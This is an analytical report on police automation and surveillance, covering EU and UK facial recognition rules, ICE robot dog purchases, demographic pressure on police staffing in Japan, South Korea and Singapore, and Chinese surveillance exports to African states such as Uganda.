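Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes: searching for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and looking for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass its own law allowing such searches. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

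These rules leave much unregulated. Police can search recorded video under lighter conditions, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. It also has no rule on when a police robot may use force. European states rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights for that, and the Convention permits killing only when it is "absolutely necessary".

In March 2025, weeks after the EU AI Act's limits on live facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban marches such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes for which the Act permits live recognition. But Hungarian police send still images to a state institute for comparison, so the government could argue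 that the search isn't live. Civil-liberties groups argued that a system fast enough to identify people during a march should count as live.

The march took place on 28 June with well over 100,000 people, and police later announced that they would not penalise those who had attended. No court had stopped the police from issuing fines. Although a fine needs no arrest, fining so many people would have been costly and unpopular. Prosecutors instead charged the mayor of Budapest, who had helped organise the event. The Hungarian government had the legal power and the software to punish a crowd by post, much as Iran punishes unveiled drivers, but the size of the crowd protected people better than EU law did.

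Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent ban. Its police park vans with live facial recognition in busy streets. When the software finds a match, officers nearby check the alert and decide whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police counted 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The vans select people, as Hebron's checkpoints do, but they don't reduce the number of officers needed for an arrest.

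Britain's Court of Appeal ruled against one police force's use of live facial recognition in 2020 because its policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. The force rewrote the policy and kept using them. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that 13 forces now use facial recognition vans, that operators still have wide discretion, and that the legal framework is a patchwork of recommendations. The government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025, after police had been using the technology for years.

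### ICE buys robot dogs

American law requires little of a federal agency before it buys police robots, as a planned purchase by ICE illustrates. On 27 August 2026 the agency published a forecast titled "Boston Dynamics SPOT Robots Procurement" for Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and carries cameras. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) reports that ICE expected to spend $1 million to $2 million without a tender and listed an army base in Georgia as the place of performance. The stated purpose was to inspect places that might be dangerous to staff.

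A month later, ICE signed a $1,304,296 order for robot dogs, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). The seller, RADeCO, adapts Spot to handle explosives and detect chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. At Spot's list price of about $75,000, the order would cover at most 17 robots, and fewer after the cost of the added equipment. One intended use is searching tunnels under the Mexican border, according to *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026). The robots are therefore at the lowest level of automation, which is watching, and ICE says they do not replace officers.

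The main ban on arming robot dogs is commercial. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics forbids customers to turn its robots into weapons and requires American police users to publish a policy before using Spot. The company didn't answer questions about what it would do if a customer broke the rules. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that such terms would offer almost no protection during an abuse (*ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*). If agents were herding migrants with robot dogs, the migrants would have to rely on the operator's restraint at the time and on lawsuits afterwards.

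Congress could do more than the manufacturer, but it showed little sign of doing so that same week. Sixteen senators asked ICE to drop a purchase of 6,000 pairs of gloves that give electric shocks, but the agency awarded the $16.7 million contract hours later. Earlier that summer, Congress had given ICE more than three times its annual funding. The agency spent nearly thirteen times as much on the gloves as on the robots, which suggests that it still expects its officers to make arrests themselves.

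### Fewer people to persuade

Tokson's broader argument in Lawfare explains why small purchases like this might matter later. Like Davidson and colleagues, he argues that automation would let fewer people hold a monopoly of force, in the extreme case a single person without human allies. He adds that a would-be autocrat has usually had to rise through a party or an army and gather supporters on the way, but now might need only the right to command the machines.

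Machines would also feel no shame about firing on peaceful people, and they would not leak evidence of abuses. The rest of the argument is that if cameras and software can catch almost anyone committing a minor offence, such as jaywalking, the police can choose whom to arrest based on politics without paying for a huge force.

The argument about cost fits present technology fairly well. The claim about a monopoly of force is a forecast, since a commander with robot dogs still needs officers to break up a crowd. That claim also fits a county better than the whole United States, which has about 18,000 police agencies under different commanders. Tokson worries about local officials as well as presidents, and notes that powerful sheriffs have a long history of corruption. A sheriff with twenty deputies would need only a few capable machines to stop depending on them, though state and federal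 forces could still remove him.

Tokson wants courts to act before automated policing exists. He would let police search recorded video after a reported crime but might bar software from reporting crimes on its own. Local civilian boards could decide which offences machines may police.

### Six systems compared

Sania and two colleagues tested whether the features that make AI useful for repression differ between democracies and autocracies. They expected large differences. They chose six systems and traced each through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to oversight and current use. Their evidence came from audits, procurement notices, leaked material and journalism, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. They looked for features that enabled any of six authoritarian practices, such as expanding coercion, weakening accountability or punishing people before they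 act.

| System | Country | What it does | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Expanding |
| Facial-recognition vans | Britain | Compare passing faces with a watch list | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Dismantled after bias audits |
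| Lavender | Israel | Named suspected militants in Gaza as targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flags people in Xinjiang for investigation | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | Expanding |

The expected divide between democracies and autocracies did not appear. Systems in both merged large amounts of data, escaped regulation or had safeguards that users ignored. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target named by Lavender. American police have to record why they search Flock's data, but often enter reasons too vague for an auditor to use. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws on the data. Because so many bodies run the cameras, it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse, and no single authority can shut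 the network down. However, Bernard notes that control of information and pre-emptive repression were more prominent in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mainly on paper were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones.

The study is weaker evidence about whether legal restraints work. It looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later research, so it could hardly find that democracies have better restraints. It also records whether a feature is present more than how much harm it does, so a careless check before an air strike and a vague entry in a number-plate search both count as weak safeguards. The researchers warn against generalising from six such different systems. However, the only system they could document being formally dismantled, SlimmeCheck, belonged to a democracy. Amsterdam's officials dropped it after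 it performed worse than the existing method in tests.

### Delay, or a restraint that needs defenders

Supporters of legal restraints can argue that these restraints delay automation until it is safe and accountable. Their best example is Amsterdam, which tested a system, published the results and gave it up. San Francisco dropped its policy on lethal robots within a week, and New York's police cancelled a Spot contract in 2021 after public objections. But some of these delays were short. New York has since deployed two robot dogs, and a department with hundreds of vacancies may find it easier to persuade the public next time. The delays also didn't always lead to clearer rules. Britain, for example, has long used facial recognition without a dedicated law.

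The other view is that legal restraints work only while courts and legislatures are willing to enforce them. In Hungary the legislature itself gave police the new powers. In Los Angeles the courts were willing, but took months to end the deployment. This view fits national security agencies better than the first one does, because they can buy machines quickly and keep much of their use secret, while judges usually hear a case only after someone has been harmed.

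Tokson's example from South Korea suggests that enforcing legal limits also depends on how soldiers and police act. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the members demanded it, but they had to meet and vote first. Staff barricaded the doors, and soldiers who met unarmed resistance did not fire. A spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Inside, 190 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. If obedient machines had held the doors, the members would still have had the legal right to overrule him, but they could not have entered the chamber to vote.

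## Do shrinking populations and police shortages push states to automate?

Shortages of recruits seem to lead police forces to automate, as shortages of workers do in factories, but only where a government also has money and an agency or industry eager to build robots. South Korea, where soldiers' reluctance helped to defeat martial law in 2024, has a fast-ageing population and too few police officers for patrol. It plans to buy 300 police patrol robots in 2027. Singapore, which also has few young people, has used patrol robots at its airport since 2023. So far, such robots are used only to keep watch. Japan's population is older than either country's, but its police have mostly responded to a severe shortage by closing posts and relaxing rules for recruits.

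### What ageing did to factories

The best evidence that ageing leads to automation comes from industry. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compares how fast 60 countries were ageing with how many industrial robots they added per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014. It measures ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. It includes forecasts up to 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so its buyer has to think about future workers too.

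Robots per thousand workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in rapidly ageing countries and from 0.40 to 1.90 in slowly ageing ones. In the main estimate, a 20-point larger rise in the ratio, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, goes with three more robots per thousand workers over the period. That is half the gap in robot adoption between the two countries. Ageing by itself accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across all 60 countries.

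The correlation between ageing and robot adoption could mislead, because migrants move to places with good jobs, so a country's industry can change its age mix. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the test using only the ageing predicted by birth rates from 1950 to 1984, which robot sales decades later could not have influenced. The estimated effect grew slightly.

Population size made no difference to robot adoption after accounting for ageing. On this evidence, a country that shrinks but keeps the same mix of ages has no special reason to buy robots. The pressure to automate comes from a shortage of people under about 55, who do most manual production work.

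The sample also omits several of the states compared here. The economists left out Japan and Russia because the definitions used in their robot statistics had changed. They excluded Iran, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and the UAE because those countries had few robots and immigration heavily shapes their populations.

### Why police forces differ from factories

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm gives a task to a machine when W/A > P, where W is the worker's wage, A is how much a worker produces compared with a machine, and P is the cost of the machine. Ageing raises W by making suitable workers scarce. For an arrest, though, A is practically infinite, because a robot that cannot arrest anyone produces nothing, so no wage is high enough to make that robot worth buying for the task. The economists found the same pattern across industries, with ageing leading to more robots where robots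 could do more of the work.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against using older estimates of how factory robots affect jobs to predict the effects of humanoids, because factory robots did repetitive work in structured settings. Unlike a street fight, a guarded gate or an airport corridor resembles such a setting.

A labour shortage may also put less pressure to automate on a police force than on a company. A car maker that can't hire loses sales to its rivals, but a police force has no rivals and can answer calls more slowly. Governments set police pay by fixed scales, so a shortage may leave posts empty instead of raising wages, and empty posts save money. A ruler who fears defection might pay more for a machine than the labour it replaces is worth, but that motive is unrelated to ageing.

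### Japan closes police boxes

About 43,000 people took Japan's police entrance exams in the 2024 fiscal year, just over half the 2015 number, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Police Academy Rules to Become Easier* (2026). The Japan Times (2025) reported that police in over 30 of the 47 prefectures missed their hiring targets between fiscal 2021 and 2023, and that around 30% of applicants with job offers turned them down. Tokyo's police are 3,060 officers short this fiscal year, according to Ziegler's *Japans Hauptstadt kämpft mit einem Fackkräftemangel bei der Polizei* (2026).

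The number of people taking Japan's police exam has fallen far faster than the population aged 15 to 34, according to the National Police Agency, so ageing explains only part of the decline. A senior Tokyo police official told the Mainichi newspaper that night duty and strict discipline were to blame, and Japan Today's *The job involves overnight duty* republished the remark.

To make the job more attractive, the agency has asked police academies to review their rules on smartphones and hairstyles, and it plans better housing, mid-career hiring and tie-ins with popular anime. None of the recruitment measures that Jiji lists involves a robot. The police are also doing less, with Tokyo's *koban*, or neighbourhood police boxes, closing at night and forces elsewhere merging small posts, as Ziegler's *Japans Polizei schließt immer mehr kleine Dienststellen wegen Personalmangels* (2026) describes.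 One Tokyo ward has installed 33 facial recognition cameras, but they are part of a municipal pilot to find missing children and elderly people, according to News On Japan's *Local Governments in Japan Tap Into AI*.

### South Korea loses its conscripts

From 1983, young South Korean men could do their military service in the police, where they managed demonstrations, patrolled, directed traffic and guarded embassies. The government reduced their number in stages from 2018 and discharged the last of them on 17 May 2023. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'Adieu! Uimu Police'... Last Batch Discharged Today*, the government phased them out partly because the pool of conscripts was shrinking and partly because President Moon Jae-in had promised to create public jobs.

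In South Korea, regular officers rather than machines took over the work of conscript police. By the time the conscript force was abolished in 2023, the police had lost 74 conscript units since 2018 and added only 37 riot units. After a series of knife attacks in August 2023, the government considered recruiting up to 8,000 conscripts again, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Possibility of Reinstating Auxiliary Police Just 3 Months After Complete Abolition*. Within days, it turned to reassigning existing officers instead.

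South Korea is still reassigning police officers. Its preventive patrol units had shrunk from 2,630 officers to 878 by September 2026 because a criminal justice reform had created more work for investigators, according to Seoul Shinmun's *경찰 또 ‘인력 돌려막기’* (2026). Segye Ilbo reported in July that the police had also cut about 1,000 riot officers, although a study they had commissioned found the remaining force barely sufficient. The number of authorised police posts rose by about 10% in ten years, but the number of officers on leave for childcare, illness and other reasons more than tripled, according to Chae's *경찰 업무는 느는데 휴직 10년 새 3배 ↑* (2026). Much of the shortage of officers on the streets therefore comes from new duties and increased leave, which would also strain the police in a country with a young population.

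The draft budget for 2027 includes 45 billion won (about $30 million) for crime-prevention robots, according to ZDNet Korea's *경찰, 내년 일선 경찰서마다 순찰로봇 보급* (2026). The South Korean police want at least one patrol robot for each of 262 stations and 18 regional headquarters. A pilot model in the city of Suwon makes four rounds a night near a historic palace and alerts a control centre and a nearby police box if it detects a scream or a fall. Planned robot spending totals 56 billion won, or about 0.4% of the 14.26 trillion won police budget for 2026, according to The Financial News (2025).

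Kim Jong-cheol, the acting police chief, said the robots would assist officers on patrol, and that he mainly expected them to make policing more visible to the public. He also said data from the patrols could lead to more government investment in the technology. The plan sounds as much like industrial policy as a response to the shortage. Three hundred robots that cannot intervene would not make up for the 1,752 officers who have left the patrol units.

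### Democracies with younger populations

American and British police have also struggled to hire, although their populations are younger than Japan's. In a survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, an American association of police leaders, large departments had over 5% fewer officers at the start of 2024 than four years earlier, while smaller ones had recovered. British police numbers follow budgets more closely than birth rates. England and Wales recruited 20,000 additional officers between 2019 and 2023 after years of budget cuts. By March 2025 they had about 146,000 officers, some 1,300 fewer than a year before.

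Both countries have automated tasks that come before and after an arrest. American departments send drones to emergency calls and use software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. British forces use facial recognition vans and software that removes personal details from case files. These tools save officers' time, but New York's police still responded to their shortage in 2025 by lowering the education requirement for recruits.

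### Singapore's patient robots

Singapore looks like an easy place to automate policing. Women there have fewer than one child each on average, the government is rich and the streets are orderly. The same party has governed since 1959, and even a lone protester needs a permit. Courts and voters are unlikely to stop the police from buying robots.

Singapore's police used an early patrol robot at large events in 2018, according to the local news site Stomp. Robots began regular patrols at Changi Airport's Terminal 4 in April 2023, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Operationalisation Of Patrol Robots At Changi Airport Terminal 4* (2023). The patrols started with two robots, according to The Express Tribune's *Police robots now patrol at Singapore airport* (2023). The robots are about 1.7 metres tall, move on wheels and can raise a camera on a mast. Officers watch the video from a control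 room and can talk to passers-by through the robots.

The Singapore Police Force will add robots at more airport terminals and some public transport stations from 2027, according to its *From Frontlines to Frontiers* (2026). The new robots will also carry defibrillators and touchscreens. The rollout is slow, even though airports suit such machines better than most places because they have flat floors, plentiful power and officers nearby. If a traveller ignores a robot, it can only call an officer.

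The clearest case of substitution is at sea, where an unmanned boat has replaced one crewed patrol twice a week since March 2026. If each patrol took four officers 12 hours, the boat would save 96 working hours a week, or between two and three full-time jobs. In *Unmanned, but never without a human touch*, a Home Affairs ministry article, Tan (2026) describes the boat as still under trial and says operators use a remote link to investigate threats and warn other vessels.

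Drones have flown patrols from eight launch stations since May 2026 under remote oversight. One operator can supervise several of the more mature systems at once, while an officer stands ready to intervene with newer ones. The police also use a humanoid robot called CERA for public outreach, where it tells stories about crime prevention and poses for photographs.

Singapore's law leaves the police so much freedom that legal restraint can't explain why its robots carry no weapons and make no arrests. Technical limits and official caution are likelier reasons. Ageing doesn't fully explain the purchases. Singapore had already been ageing for decades when the government created HTX, its science and technology agency for policing and other home-security services, at the end of 2019, and Stomp reports that development sped up after that.

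### The cost of one guarded post

Keeping one guard at a post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 officers working 40 hours each. Each officer probably misses about eight weeks a year through leave, sickness and training, which raises the number to five.

Suppose that a patrol robot costs $100,000, close to the average in South Korea's budget, and lasts five years. Each post needs two, so that one can work while the other charges or is repaired. With annual maintenance and software at 15% of the purchase price, the pair costs $70,000 a year. Suppose also that ten posts share one operator and two officers who respond to alarms. Filling those three positions around the clock takes 15 people, or 1.5 per post.

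| Yearly cost of one post | High-wage state | Low-wage state |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, including benefits | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Five officers, no robot | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Two $100,000 robots plus 1.5 people | $220,000 | $77,500 |
| Two $15,000 robot dogs plus 1.5 people | $160,500 | $18,000 |

The expensive robot cuts costs by more than half in the rich state but triples them in the poor one. It breaks even when an officer costs $20,000 a year. At the price DEEP Robotics charges for a Chinese security robot dog, the break-even point falls to $3,000, so even the poor state would save a little. That saving could disappear, because a poor state might have to pay foreign technicians and replace worn-out dogs sooner than planned.

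The staffing assumption matters more than the robot's price. If an operator could watch only two posts, each post would need 3.5 people and the $100,000 robot would break even at a wage of about $47,000. If an officer had to stay beside the robot, it would save nothing at any wage. New York's police leased a patrol robot for a subway station in 2023 at about $9 an hour, or $79,000 for a year of continuous use. Officers accompanied it, and the police withdrew it within months.

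A robot also has to be better value than a camera and a locked gate, which can use the same operator and response officers and need no spare unit to cover charging time. A moving robot is worth its extra cost only if the post covers a large area or people behave better when they see the robot. Kim's hope of making policing more visible is therefore a better argument for robots than saving on wages.

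### Cheaper ways to fill a shift

Governments short of police usually look for more people before they automate. Russia turned to war veterans, and the Gulf monarchies hire foreign soldiers. Singapore uses robots alongside conscripts, Nepalese Gurkhas, and auxiliary police from Malaysia and Taiwan. Because Singapore also uses nearly every other remedy, it is hard to credit the robots with solving a shortage.

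Private guards can cover simple posts for less than police officers, but they can be in short supply too. Japan had 655 openings for every 100 people seeking security jobs in 2025, and 47% of its guards in 2024 were aged 60 or over, according to Japan Today's *Japan police panel starts talks to allow more foreign security workers*. The government's first move has been to consider admitting more foreign guards, and the panel is due to report by January 2027. Guarding is the part of security work that today's robots do best, so Japan's decision is a better test of whether ageing pushes states to automate than police recruitment is.

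## Can poorer autocracies buy automated policing from abroad?

Poorer autocracies can buy machines that watch people and pick out suspects, and many have. Several also own armed drones, which they use mainly against rebels. None is documented as having bought a police robot that can disperse a crowd or make an arrest. At the wages they pay, a $100,000 patrol robot would cost more than the officers it replaced. Rulers who need more force than their own men can supply have often hired foreign fighters instead.

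### What is for sale

Chinese city-surveillance packages make up the largest part of the trade. A package typically includes cameras, software, training and technical support, and Chinese state-linked banks often lend the money, Wairagala Wakabi says in the CIVICUS interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Wakabi co-edited a March 2026 study of 11 African countries for the African Digital Rights Network and the British-based Institute of Development Studies. Many packages also include a control room where police can watch the streets live, according to the Institute of Development Studies. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that a typical African purchase is 2,000 to 5,000 cameras.

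Other countries sell tools for monitoring phones. Russian companies supply interception equipment to neighbours such as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Israeli companies sell spyware. The Ugandan newspaper The Observer reports that a Ugandan rights group has accused Rwanda of using the best-known product, made by NSO, which Rwanda has denied. Israel's government can block these sales, and in November 2021 it reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37.

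| Product | Main sellers | Examples of buyers | Highest degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| City camera packages | China | Uganda, Nigeria, Kenya, Zambia | Selects |
| Phone and internet interception | Russia, Israel | Kazakhstan, Belarus | Watches |
| Armed drones | Turkey, China, Iran | Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso | Uses force by remote control |
| Gun turrets for guarded sites | South Korea | UAE, Qatar | Uses force by remote control |

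Drones are the only machines for using force that poorer autocracies have bought in significant numbers. Ethiopia's government used Turkish, Chinese and Iranian models in its war against Tigrayan forces in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 Burkina Faso's army killed at least 60 civilians in three drone strikes, on two markets and a funeral, according to Human Rights Watch. Like Iran's Mohajer-6, the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is poorly suited to policing a city protest, because it flies high and drops guided bombs.

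Exports of police robots that can use force are much harder to find. In the nearest case, reported by the BBC in 2015, the South Korean company DoDAAM had sold automated gun turrets to guard air bases and a royal palace in the UAE, and an operator had to unlock each gun before it could fire. The UAE is rich, though, and the turrets guard fixed sites. In 2014 a South African company, Desert Wolf, announced an order for 25 drones that fire pepper balls, but the customer was a mining company.

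Some countries use machines at home that they could later export. *Turquie, Chine : fuite en avant technopolicière* (2026), from the French activist site Contre Attaque, describes a ball-shaped Chinese police robot with tear gas and net launchers, and drones that Turkish police use to order people drinking beside Istanbul's old walls to leave. Neither is known to have reached a foreign police force.

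### Who buys, and when

By late 2019 more than 80 countries had bought Chinese surveillance platforms for policing and public safety, according to a count by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens that appears in Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China* (2021). In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) found that countries of strategic importance to China and countries with high crime rates were both more likely to adopt the platforms. In her summary for Brookings, she reports relatively little correlation between adoption and a country's level of democracy.

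*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reached a different answer. The four economists started from a bibliography of surveillance deals compiled by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and added company announcements and news reports. They extracted the details with software and had research assistants check them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 deals and the United States 215.

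China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. To check whether China simply sells more of everything to the first group, the economists compared these deals with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots and genomic products, adjusting for the buyer's GDP and distance. They found that China was about equally likely to sell the other goods to either group, and that American exports had no similar tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies.

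The two findings conflict less than they seem to. China's customers also split almost evenly between mature democracies and other regimes in the economists' raw data. Autocracies tend to be poorer and buy fewer advanced goods generally, so the political tilt in China's sales is easier to see after adjusting for wealth.

The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country was about 7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year, or nearly 10 points after adjusting for each country's own trend. The smaller estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest, and Beraja and colleagues found no similar response in mature democracies or in imports from the United States. Imports of Chinese arms followed much the same pattern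 as imports of Chinese AI. Governments rarely negotiate a large camera contract within months, so unrest may have hastened deals already under discussion.

The data cover announced deals, including some between private companies, and give a price for only about 5% of them. They do not show whether the cameras were ever turned on. Elections deteriorated in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought most during unrest, but the economists think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the worse elections. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that scholars substantially overstate China's export of digital repression.

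China also trains the people who would use the equipment. Greitens and her co-authors documented 900 Chinese training programmes for foreign police and security forces in at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025, according to Strauss Center's *Chestnut Greitens Releases Report on China’s Foreign Policy Training* (2025). She had found the surveillance platforms in use in considerably fewer countries, so China may do more to improve foreign forces than to replace them.

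### Where African governments put the cameras

The 11 governments in the March 2026 study have spent at least $2 billion on such systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total is higher, because two of the countries published no figures and the rest published incomplete ones. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. All three hold competitive elections. Mauritius, which has about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $360 per resident, compared with $2 in Nigeria, but its voters still removed the government in 2024.

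Bencherif writes in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* that the study's mapping shows cameras across Africa clustered where opposition parties organise, not where ordinary crime is highest. IPS reports this finding only for Mozambique, and Wakabi says only that cameras have "reportedly" gone up in opposition areas there. Even if confirmed, the clustering would not by itself show that governments were targeting the opposition, because African opposition parties are often strongest in big cities, which also have the most crime, traffic and reliable electricity. A fair test would compare camera sites with both votes and crime, district by district.

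There is little sign that cameras replaced human enforcers during Mozambique's later unrest. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Mozambique* (2026) reports that after the disputed election of October 2024, about 400 people died in protests and the response to them, and unidentified gunmen, some in security uniforms, shot dead at least ten opposition officials. Forbidden Stories' *A campaign of disappearances* investigates surveillance of government critics, along with abductions and killings. Surveillance may have helped the attackers find their victims, but people still carried out the attacks.

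Kenya's cameras did not keep crowds out of parliament in Nairobi on 25 June 2024. Police shot protesters, and the next day the president withdrew the tax bill that had provoked them. The authorities monitored activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025, and several were later abducted, according to a summary of the study by the law firm CMS, *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026). A camera network seems more useful to a government for finding organisers afterwards than for stopping a crowd.

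### Uganda's cameras, from contract to election

Uganda is the best case for tracing how a purchased system was used. President Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986. His police bought a $126 million camera system from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019). To help pay for it, parliament approved a $104 million loan in 2019 from Standard Chartered, a British bank, according to Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*. Police put 3,233 cameras in and around the capital, Kampala, and another 2,446 in other towns and along highways.

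Ugandan opposition politicians expected the police to use the CCTV system against them. BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019) cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officials break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician turned politician. Huawei denied this.

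The first big test came on 18 November 2020, when police arrested Wine on his way to a campaign rally and protests broke out in several towns. Security forces killed 54 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *One Year Later, No Justice for Victims of Uganda's Lethal Clampdown* (2021). Police then confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them track down some of the more than 836 people they arrested. *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives Museveni's count of 522 operators and 50 commanders in 83 monitoring centres. The cameras helped police find people to arrest, but armed men had put down the protests.

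By March 2022, 1,776 of the 5,153 cameras, about a third, were out of order, according to a newspaper report. Matooke Republic (2022) reported that the police spokesman put the number affected by road and civil works at 450 of 5,709. Parliament later learned that repairs would cost 187 billion shillings (about $50 million), nearly half the original loan.

An unnamed source gave Daily Monitor a list of faults. Some planned fibre-optic links had never been laid, and others remained damaged. Cameras in the Kampala area lacked the memory cards meant to store footage when sites ran on backup batteries during power cuts. One police region had more than 600 kilometres of fibre and a single network technician. Officers avoided the camera department, partly because their superiors kept their expense money, and some hid their qualifications to avoid being posted there.

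Maintenance of the network then led to corruption allegations. In a letter of May 2026, Museveni wrote that after sanctions hit Huawei in 2019, the interior ministry chose a Ugandan company, Dealan Associates, to maintain the network. Police still named Huawei as the project's contractor in 2022, however. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* reports his allegation that officials held up Dealan's payment of 31.37 billion shillings to demand kickbacks. He sent three of them on forced leave. Nile Post's *Where Is Police?* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said in June 2026 that a significant number of cameras were still out of order.

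Between the two scandals, Museveni faced Wine again in the presidential election of 15 January 2026. Police recruited 99,000 temporary constables for more than 50,000 polling stations, according to Sanyu FM's *Police Push for Absorption of 90,000 Polling Constables into Private Security Firms*. That was about 17 for every camera. Soldiers and armoured vehicles patrolled Kampala, and security forces used live ammunition, tear gas and water cannon against opposition rallies, as Nakamatte (2026) describes in *The role of the military and the internet blackout in Uganda’s polls*.

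The government also shut down public internet access two days before the vote, which disrupted the state's own biometric voter-identification kits. Many polling stations struggled to use them, and some went back to checking voters by hand. Museveni won a seventh term with about 72% of the vote. An Associated Press report carried by Arab News, *Ugandan voters face soldiers in the street and an Internet shutdown* (2026), cites analysts who think that at 81 he relies even more on the security forces. His son commands the military, and putting a relative in charge is an older way to keep an army loyal.

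### Why the machines stop working

Cameras need power, a network connection and someone to clean the lens, and Uganda had trouble with all three. Solar panels could help with power, and local storage could help with poor connections. But dust and rain still damage cameras, and a poor state's best technicians can usually earn more outside the police.

Facial recognition also depends on records, because the police can identify a face on camera only if they have a named photograph to match it with. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Uganda has run into problems even with vehicles, which should be easier to identify than people. In 2021 it hired a Russian company to supply digital number plates that let the authorities track cars, but Nile Post's sources say that nearly 80,000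 of the plates cannot be traced. In June 2025 the government began sending drivers automatic fines, but it suspended the scheme within weeks after a public outcry over the penalties.

Uganda's police are more than 23,000 officers short, according to Sanyu FM's *Auditor General Raises Concern Over Police Manpower Deficit*. At $5,000 a year each, the $126 million for the Huawei contract could instead have paid about 25,000 officers for one year. Cameras should last longer than a year, but only if the government keeps paying for repairs. In March 2025 the police sought another $62 million for a third phase of the camera network, according to Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network*.

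Loans make automated policing easy to buy because the lender pays the supplier at the start, while a later government repays the debt and pays for maintenance. Zambia spent over $250 million on Chinese surveillance, according to the Institute of Development Studies. It defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, though cameras were a tiny part of what it owed. Malawi, by contrast, turned down a Chinese package.

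Vendor dependence takes a different form here than in the Gulf. Uganda lost reliable maintenance rather than suffering a sudden cut-off like the American one of June 2026, and its cameras failed a few at a time. A supplier's government could exploit this dependence by delaying spare parts without announcing sanctions. The danger would be greater with an armed robot, because a ruler might discover the fault only when he needed the robot against a crowd.

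### Hiring Russians instead

Foreign fighters can start work within weeks, need no identity database and can arrest people. Russia's Wagner group built a business supplying them in Africa. After its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in August 2023, the Russian defence ministry created its own force, Africa Corps, to take over the business, but Wagner stayed in Mali until mid-2025 and in the Central African Republic even longer.

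Wagner fighters arrived in the Central African Republic in 2018 and guarded President Faustin-Archange Touadéra. When rebels advanced on the capital around the end of 2020, Russians and Rwandan soldiers helped drive them back. Companies linked to Wagner received mining rights, including a large gold mine. A ruler without cash can pay foreign fighters this way more easily than he can pay a software company. In 2024 Reuters reported that up to 200 Russian instructors had gone to Equatorial Guinea to help protect President Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled since 1979.

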